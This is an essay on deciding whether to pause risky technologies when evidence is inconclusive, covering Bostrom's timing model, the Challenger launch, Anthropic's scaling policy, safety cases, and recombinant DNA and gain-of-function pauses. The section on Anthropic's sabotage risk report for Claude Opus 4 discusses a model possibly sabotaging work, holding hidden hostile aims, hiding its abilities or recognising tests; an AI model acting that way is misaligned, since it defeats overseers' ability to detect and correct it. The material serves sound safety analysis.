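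The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An optimist here expects AI to do more good than harm, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people learn of harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

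Gans has found a weakness in the case for waiting. If nobody learns anything during a pause, the pause only postpones the same decision. For example, laboratory tests might show no harm from a new social media algorithm but miss its effects on a whole society.

However, Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, where people can notice harm and respond. Learning by doing is a poor way to find out whether a system could cause a catastrophe, since the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Some releases are also harder to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded.

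A developer can combine the two approaches by releasing a model to a few users, watching what happens, and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest studying experiments of this kind in a few sectors. But a small release can reveal only the harms that appear on a small scale.

### Bostrom's case for short pauses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the deaths caused by delay could justify taking enormous risks. He considers AI that far exceeds human abilities and could cure ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with a fatal disease who is considering dangerous surgery.

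His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. This is the break-even formula again, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If success raised the average only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The model counts only people alive today. If the alternative were to launch superintelligence safely after they had all died, extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. If there were 17,000 future lifetimes of 80 years for each person now alive, counting them would lower the limit from 97% to 0.1%. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

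The model also measures outcomes only by average life expectancy. By the same arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, a trade almost everyone would reject.

When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, he finds that it is often best for developers to delay launch by a few months or years rather than launch as soon as they can. Waiting is worth little if safety work barely progresses, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very fast. He expects progress to be fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and pause there.

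He also models a series of safety tests. A system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, so the tests can hardly distinguish it from one with a 20% risk. They are better at identifying systems almost certain to be disastrous. Even with such weak tests, a developer does better by launching earlier if the system passes and later if it fails than by fixing a date in advance.

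Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful countries or into the military. Computer chips may keep improving, so AI advances in a sudden leap when the pause ends. A temporary halt could also become permanent. These possibilities are plausible, but they depend on how governments design the pause, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are.

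In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom advises pausing at the last stage. But developers may not be willing to stop when they are closest to an enormous prize.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists, who built the first atomic bombs, required before ruling out an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered why they settled on that figure rather than a higher one, and whether they consciously considered the question at all.

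In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, release more heat and set off a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled agreeing that the bombs must never be made unless the calculations showed firmly that they could not explode the air or the sea.

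Three years later the novelist Pearl Buck published a different account in *The American Weekly*, based on an interview with Compton. In her version, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had done some of the first calculations, disputed this, maintaining that ignition was impossible and that there had never been a probability to calculate.

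If Compton did set that limit of three in a million, the break-even formula implies that he treated the end of the world as about 333,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so the risk amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Someone who feared that Germany would build the bomb first could easily have thought that risk worthwhile, at least if they counted only people already alive.

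The physicists may not have been able to know that the risk was so low. If their argument had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of igniting the atmosphere given a flaw would have had to be below 0.3% to keep the total under three in a million. They had a strong physical reason to think it was, because hot air should lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could replace it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained this in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

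Checking the calculations caused almost no delay, because in 1942 the bomb was still three years away. By July 1945, when the scientists tested it, Germany had surrendered, so getting the bomb before Germany was no longer a benefit of continuing. By the formula, the acceptable risk should therefore have been lower than in 1942.

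## Who has to prove what when the evidence is inconclusive

In an earlier example, a model that had passed an imperfect safety test still had about a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. Two reviewers who agree about the evidence and the risk can still describe this result differently. One can truthfully write "we have not shown that it is safe", which sounds like a reason to stop, while the other can write "we have not shown that it is dangerous", which sounds like a reason to go on.

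The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer that must show the risk is below 1% before continuing would have to stop, but it could continue if its critics had to show that the model is more likely dangerous than not. Under the second rule, it could continue even after the model failed a poor test, such as the one in the earlier table, where a fail left only a 47% chance of danger.

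The break-even formula compares the estimated risk with a single limit, so it doesn't require a rule about who has the burden of proof. People who can't agree on the risk or the limit do need one, because they still have to decide whether to pause the research. The burden of proof also affects how much evidence is produced. A developer that has to show its research is safe has a reason to pay for good tests, whereas one that is allowed to continue until someone else shows danger may be better off not looking for it.

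American law has placed the burden of proof sometimes on companies and sometimes on the government. Since 1962, companies have had to show regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. For industrial chemicals, a 1976 law required the government to show that a product already on the market posed an unreasonable risk. Doctors had known for decades that asbestos causes cancer when the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of it in 1989. A court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency hadn't shown that milder rules would be inadequate.

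### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to persuade NASA to postpone the next morning's launch of Challenger. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of each booster stiffened in the cold, which could let hot gas leak out and destroy the shuttle. Forecasters expected overnight temperatures between 18 and 26°F (−8 to −3°C). Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C).

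Some of the evidence weakened the engineers' case. Gas had leaked past O-rings on several earlier flights, including one launched at 75°F, and all of them had landed safely. The damage had been much worse in cooler weather, but no shuttle had launched in weather nearly this cold. NASA's managers objected that the engineers could not prove the O-rings would fail.

Brian Russell, one of the engineers, still thinks nobody could have met that standard. "Essentially, you have to show that it's going to fail," he said in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. The engineers could show only that the risk would be much higher than usual. Thiokol's executives broke off the call to confer, and one of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". The company then withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after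 lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

NASA's written procedure put the burden of proof the other way round. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, contractors had to certify in writing that their equipment was ready to fly, and each level of management then had to endorse the certification. Roger Boisjoly, another of the engineers, testified that reviews normally required them to show that a flight was safe, but that on this night they had to show that it was unsafe. NASA and Thiokol were under a lot of pressure to launch. NASA had already postponed the flight five times. Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters caused a delay, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal.

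The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings and left out the rest. Of the 24 earlier flights, all four with O-ring temperatures of 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was 35 in 10,626, or about one in 300. This is strong evidence that cold was dangerous, but it wouldn't have proved that the next launch would fail.

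Communication was a problem as well as the burden of proof. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the engineers' objections, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. Even the people who took part in the discussions understood them differently. After the first call that evening, one NASA manager believed Thiokol had recommended a delay, while another thought it had only raised questions that someone needed to look into.

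### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have largely set their own burden of proof, and they can change it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

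Under the first version, Anthropic relied on tests it had specified in advance, which were supposed to include a safety margin equal to a roughly sixfold increase in computing power. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Some tests also omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, though Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low.

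Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, changed the burden of proof. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than wait for the model to trigger a preset test. If Anthropic could not make that argument, it would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. But it could not rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model, so it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. These included filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security to stop anyone stealing the model.

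Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by bypassing the filters than by theft. That argument is reasonable, but a company has less to prove if it can change a standard just before having to meet it.

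In this case, inconclusive evidence led Anthropic to be more cautious, at what it called a reasonable cost, and it did not have to stop anything. But declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could mean a long pause, which, as GovAI points out, gave Anthropic an incentive not to do so.

The promise also had an exception in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was broader, saying that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then invest significantly in urging the American government to act.

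### Why doubt made a weak case to outsiders

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company would add its own safeguards and also use its evidence as a public warning to persuade governments and other developers to act. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its biology evidence, for example, was in the "zone of ambiguity" described earlier, too weak to show whether a model was safe or dangerous.

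Within Anthropic, this doubt was enough to justify new filters because the company had agreed to bear the burden of showing safety. Governments and rival companies had not agreed to that, so Anthropic needed to show danger to persuade them to accept burdensome restrictions, and it could only say that it was unsure. Anthropic itself said that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case". Governments had also become more interested in economic growth and competition than in AI safety.

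In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on all frontier developers, so if one stopped and the rest did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. In addition, Anthropic could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

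The argument about rivals fits the break-even rule, under which stopping is worth less if someone else would cause the same disaster anyway. But the argument depends on a prediction about what rivals would do. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", though it looked likely. The company therefore gave up its promise before it had evidence that keeping the promise would do harm.

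Version 3.0 also removed a lower threshold for automated research. Previously, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that it was becoming difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. The remaining threshold was much higher, requiring AI to double the pace of progress.

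In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the overall pace of progress must actually double, or be expected to. It reasoned that AI could make progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. A speed-up like the one METR estimated in October 2026 would therefore not cross the threshold by itself, even if the true figure were above two.

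| Version | What Anthropic relies on | What happens if the evidence settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests specified in advance | It continues unless a model triggers a test |
| 2.0, October 2024 | An argument that the model is well below the threshold | It adds safeguards, or pauses if it cannot |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A risk report weighing risks and benefits | It keeps its existing safeguards, and may continue if it explains why |

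### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still thinks developers should bear the burden of proof, provided that they all do. It recommends requiring every frontier developer to make a "strong argument" that its systems will not cause a catastrophe, ideally to an outside body that decides whether the argument is good enough. It has not promised to meet this standard if other developers do not.

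Anthropic's unconditional promises are more modest. It will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, publish risk reports, and publish a roadmap of safety goals and report on its progress. The goals are not binding. One was to find ways around its weapons filters more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders who try to do so for rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

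The policy also lists two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and release. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a large, first-rate research team.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
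- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In each case, the burden of proof depends on what Anthropic is uncertain about. Anthropic must delay if it cannot tell whether its own model is safe, but its promise to delay does not apply if it cannot tell what its competitors are doing. Companies keep much of their research secret, so the promise may rarely apply, no matter how weak the evidence of safety is. According to the policy, Anthropic will often lack the information to know whether it is in either situation.

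After readers asked about this, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The July version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed its next big training run (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This suggests that a company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders have less reason to expect a pause when there is no promise.

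GovAI at first reacted negatively to version 3.0, mainly because it thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have damaged the company's reputation, and keeping it would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A risk report that admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies a release would have neither effect. Some people also felt misled because Anthropic had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was.

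GovAI's view became more positive on closer study. It considered three options Anthropic would have had after reaching a threshold whose requirements it could not meet. The company could pause and fall behind. It could use the exception in the footnote, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and say so, which GovAI thought was best. GovAI had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

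That is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't explain why the remaining promises are so weak. GovAI suggests the company could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. If only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic's argument implies, GovAI thinks the company should campaign harder for it.

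GovAI also objected that Anthropic would be assessing its own work. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a model was highly capable and the public risk report left out important information, and the company's leaders would decide whether both conditions were met. In April 2026 Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, request such a review.

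The reports can still contain embarrassing information. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that filters meant to stop misuse for biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. In the same report, Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had given in February. A promise to pause might not have revealed this, but the disclosure did not stop anything either.

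### Asking assessors for safety or for danger

The burden of proof determines what happens if an assessment is inconclusive, but the task given to the assessors can affect what they find. The best-known warning about this comes from an official inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently led work on a safety case that was supposed to identify such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork, and BAE had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved without making this clear to the defence ministry.

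Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to look for risks. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

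NASA went ahead with the Challenger launch because engineers couldn't prove it was dangerous. The problem lay in launching on inconclusive evidence, not in asking engineers to look for danger. An AI developer can ask its analysts to look for danger and still refuse to continue until they have ruled it out.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applies a similar argument to AI companies in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He thinks that asking researchers to write a safety case makes them argue that a model is safe. That would matter less if companies stopped when the case was weak, but Greenblatt expects them to go ahead regardless, so the researchers would be under pressure to justify a decision the company had already made.

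Greenblatt would rather have companies publish a report of all the important evidence about risk, including incidents, broken commitments and staff views. The report would not have to quantify the risk. Independent experts would check it and comment on anything the company had removed. A reader replied that a new title would hardly make researchers more willing to write about extreme dangers, and Greenblatt accepts that companies might still play down their concerns.

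Greenblatt also gives the main objection to his own proposal, which is that developers should have to show safety, and a risk report suggests that they don't need to. There will probably be little evidence, and companies can hide bad news or avoid looking for it. "The company can't argue for safety" would then sound like a reason to pause, while "there is no compelling evidence of risk" would sound like permission to continue.

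He agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but he expects that in practice companies would write bad safety cases. He thinks pointing out the flaws would not be enough to get anyone to stop the companies, though evidence of actual danger might be. As a compromise, he suggests that a company could include a safety case and criticism of it in its risk report, and should say so when it can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

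Stopping a project only when there is evidence of danger is a realistic rule for companies that face no regulator, but it defeats part of the purpose of a burden of proof, because a company that looks less hard for danger is less likely to have to stop. Greenblatt worries about this too, and thinks that asking for safety cases would make staff even less likely to look. He also doubts that any company could currently show outsiders that its models are safe without giving them much more information. If developers were strictly required to prove safety today, every frontier developer might fail.

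### Safety cases from the start

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defends safety cases, but not the kind AI researchers have mostly proposed. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. They list the ways the system could cause harm, remove or reduce each one, and record the remaining risk and who accepts it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. AI researchers, by contrast, tend to train a model first and then look for an argument that it is safe to release.

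Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely approves a finished product. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to this kind, and that a properly made safety case does what he wants because the people writing it collect evidence about risk throughout development. They point out that the British defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. For this reason, and because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, they are sceptical of Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that evaluators read a risk case alongside the safety case.

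The ministry's decision is weak evidence against combining the two, because the ministry rejected a different proposal. But Feakins and colleagues are right that a company that starts early has more options. If its developers discover during design that a feature would make a model harder to monitor, they can leave it out. A company that discovers this just before release has to either accept an expensive delay or argue that the problem doesn't matter.

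British safety law also offers a middle position on the burden of proof. An operator has to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. If the case comes to court, the operator has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, but not that the activity was safe. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers could use this principle, because treating human extinction as an infinite harm makes even a negligible chance of it look intolerable. However, a developer could meet the standard and still leave a large risk if nobody knew how to reduce it further.

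This system relies on regulators and agreed standards, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI does not yet have suitable standards. If no one can refuse permission, a developer that starts its safety case early can still ignore it later. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most people who work with them believe they do.

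### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was an early attempt to make such an argument about a real frontier model. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explains that the company called it a risk report because "safety case" suggests a level of rigour that AI safety has not reached. It was still a roughly 60-page argument that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's sabotage was "very low".

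The team had planned to argue separately that the model could not commit serious sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that staff would catch it if it tried. None of these arguments was strong enough on its own. For example, Bowman was fairly sure that the model had no hidden hostile aims but could not rule out rare lapses. The team ended up defending a few dozen smaller claims.

An Anthropic team whose job is to challenge the company's safety work reviewed the report with access to all the same information. METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, also reviewed it. METR saw a fuller version than the public did and could request information from many parts of the company. Both groups accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, though the Anthropic team disagreed with some of the framing and METR with some details. METR's agreement is better evidence because it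 had less reason to want the model on sale.

No release depended on either review. The analysis took about six months, mostly because it required asking hundreds of people what would happen if the model did something strange. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and the report followed about five months later, after Anthropic had released newer models. If Anthropic had needed the analysis before releasing Opus 4, it would have had to delay the release. Bowman expects later reports to take less time.

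The work uncovered problems, including a weakness in file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered in two or three of the scenarios the team examined. This counts somewhat against the fear that people arguing that something is safe will overlook danger. The authors had to explain why each scenario was unlikely, and sometimes they couldn't do so until they had fixed something.

The distinction between safety cases and risk reports has since blurred. In its section on misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, defends eight main claims, all reassuring. One is that severe, widespread, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". The section also lists ways the company could be wrong, such as models hiding their abilities or recognising tests more often than it believes. This makes the section closer to a safety case that discloses its weaknesses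 than to the neutral collection of evidence Greenblatt had in mind.

### Whether lawmakers should wait for evidence

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma." If governments act early on limited evidence, their rules may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, AI may advance so quickly that they have no time to prepare.

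In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should base their rules on evidence and use rules to produce more of it. They recommend that governments encourage developers to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, give legal protection to outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitor harm after release.

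Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting biases policy towards addressing harms that have already happened and are easy to measure, over those that are new or hard to study. Companies also control much of the evidence about their own products. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more research.

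Governments may wait indefinitely if they require proof of danger that only the companies can produce and that the companies have reasons not to produce. This argument doesn't depend on those examples, in which the danger proved real. An opponent could list scares that came to nothing.

Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI laws to make risks easier to find and study. Their 15 goals include registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the models' risks, and protecting employees who report problems. Bommasani and colleagues recommend much of the same. The two groups disagree mainly over how much evidence lawmakers need before they go further and restrict what developers can do.

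Lawmakers need less evidence to justify requiring disclosure than to justify imposing a pause, because requiring disclosure does much less harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Disclosure could also give them some of the evidence they would need to decide on a pause.

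## How reassuring findings are used

When evidence looks reassuring, scientists or governments may end a pause. A developer may take risks it would otherwise have avoided, such as giving a model wider access to its systems, or go ahead with something other developers have considered and rejected. Whether any of these decisions is reasonable depends on what the finding showed and how everyone else responds to it.

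### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some worried that a modified strain might escape and spread disease.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments, including those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The deferral was to last until someone had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory complied.

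The "or" mattered because when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California seven months later, they still knew very little about the hazards, but had realised that they could breed bacteria and viruses too feeble to survive outside a laboratory. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying DNA from animals or plants could infect higher organisms. The participants still voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and let most work proceed, with containment matched to the estimated risk. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter asking for the pause. Watson now wanted to end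 it with fewer restrictions.

The scientists therefore based their decision to end the pause on what Clymer and colleagues would call a control argument. They had shown that laboratories could probably contain the organisms, but not that the organisms were harmless.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to one where scientists work through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. Donald Fredrickson, the agency's director at the time, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revising. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection.

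Experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Talbot writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that they agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. This was an inability argument, so it would hold even if someone was careless in the laboratory. It covered only one strain, and NIH held further meetings about viruses and plant diseases.

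By 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the original rules had proved unnecessarily restrictive. The relaxed rules did not take effect until January 1979. NIH had not included a procedure for revising the guidelines, and Fredrickson describes them as practically frozen for two and a half years while the agency dealt with hearings, lawsuits and bills in Congress.

NIH had also planned a direct test of the danger, in which Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin would put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and expose mice to the bacteria. In May 1977 an opponent sued to stop the experiment, and the following March a court refused to block it. The researchers published their main results in March 1979, two months after the relaxation, and reported that the bacteria had not infected the mice. Some of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected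 in other forms, though far less readily than the virus itself, and critics thought this deserved more attention. The best-known experiment on the danger supported a decision NIH had already made, although the results could still have led the agency to reverse that decision.

By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms, and Talbot wrote that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. That is strong evidence against common or obvious harms, but weaker evidence against harms that were rare or that nobody was monitoring. Much scientific uncertainty remained when governments dismantled the controls, and by then they were eager for the profits of biotechnology. The historian Susan Wright therefore rejects the account that governments removed the controls simply because the evidence justified it.

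One local pause was resolved faster. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted Harvard and MIT's recombinant DNA research at the two highest containment levels for six months. It appointed a board that included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about the subject beforehand, so the board had less expertise than NIH, but it had a deadline and only one question to answer. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

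### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Most of it is uncontroversial, but there is a dispute over experiments that could create a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The dispute began when two groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets.

In October 2014, the American government stopped new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause followed accidents in federal laboratories that did not involve this kind of work. The government expected to replace the pause with a decision or policy, according to *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), by a working group of the government's biosecurity advisory board, the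 NSABB. The government did not tie the end of the pause to a particular level of safety.

NIH commissioned a risk assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It cost $1.1 million and ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, the study's leader, Casagrande (2016), told the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) that only a small minority of laboratory accidents with the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would lead to a pandemic. Most of the modifications his team studied would produce a virus that posed no more risk than the natural 1918 flu strain. That is only mildly comforting, because the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people.

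The assessment estimated how much risk the modified viruses added to research on natural ones, not how likely a pandemic was overall. Casagrande said it was "impossible" to turn results from animals or cells into predictions about human epidemics. His team relied on interviews when there were no published data on laboratory practice, and only the researchers who did the work knew some of the details it needed.

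Other scientists had tried to estimate the absolute risk, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than three million. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory doing such work would start a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per year. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that his own work would do so less than once in 33 billion years. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, a figure like Fouchier's gives a decision-maker very little information.

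According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), the board accepted that "only a small subset" of the research needed additional oversight. It recommended an extra review before funding for that subset and thought some experiments should not go ahead at all. At the meeting, Casagrande said the draft did not entirely match his team's findings on one kind of experiment. One of his colleagues said many researchers had stopped work because they feared the pause might apply to them and could not find out whether it did.

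The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the agency removed it under a new government framework for reviewing proposals. The head of NIH said this was not a significant shift, because the agency had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause. A critic quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* was "not persuaded" that the work was likely to do more good than harm. These statements are compatible. The risk assessment had helped officials decide which experiments to worry about, and the framework gave them a way to decide case by case, but neither showed that the remaining risk was low.

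In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", to last until his administration had written a stricter policy. He also ended such funding in China and other countries whose oversight he considered inadequate. NIH identified dozens of projects that might qualify. The order set a 120-day deadline for the policy, but the deadline passed in September without one. Nobody had measured the risk again before the order. The new administration suspended funding because it didn't trust the old review process. If a pause ends with a review procedure instead of a finding about the risk, a later administration that distrusts the procedure can bring the pause back.

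### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth generally uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that people, animals and plants might have little immunity to such an organism, and that predators that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

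This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed, and it is stricter than the condition set in 1974. The 38 scientists did not accept containment as a substitute for evidence of safety, even if the bacteria were engineered to die outside the laboratory. They also gave up less than the biologists in 1974, who had to put off experiments that they were ready to do. The 38 scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and they did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

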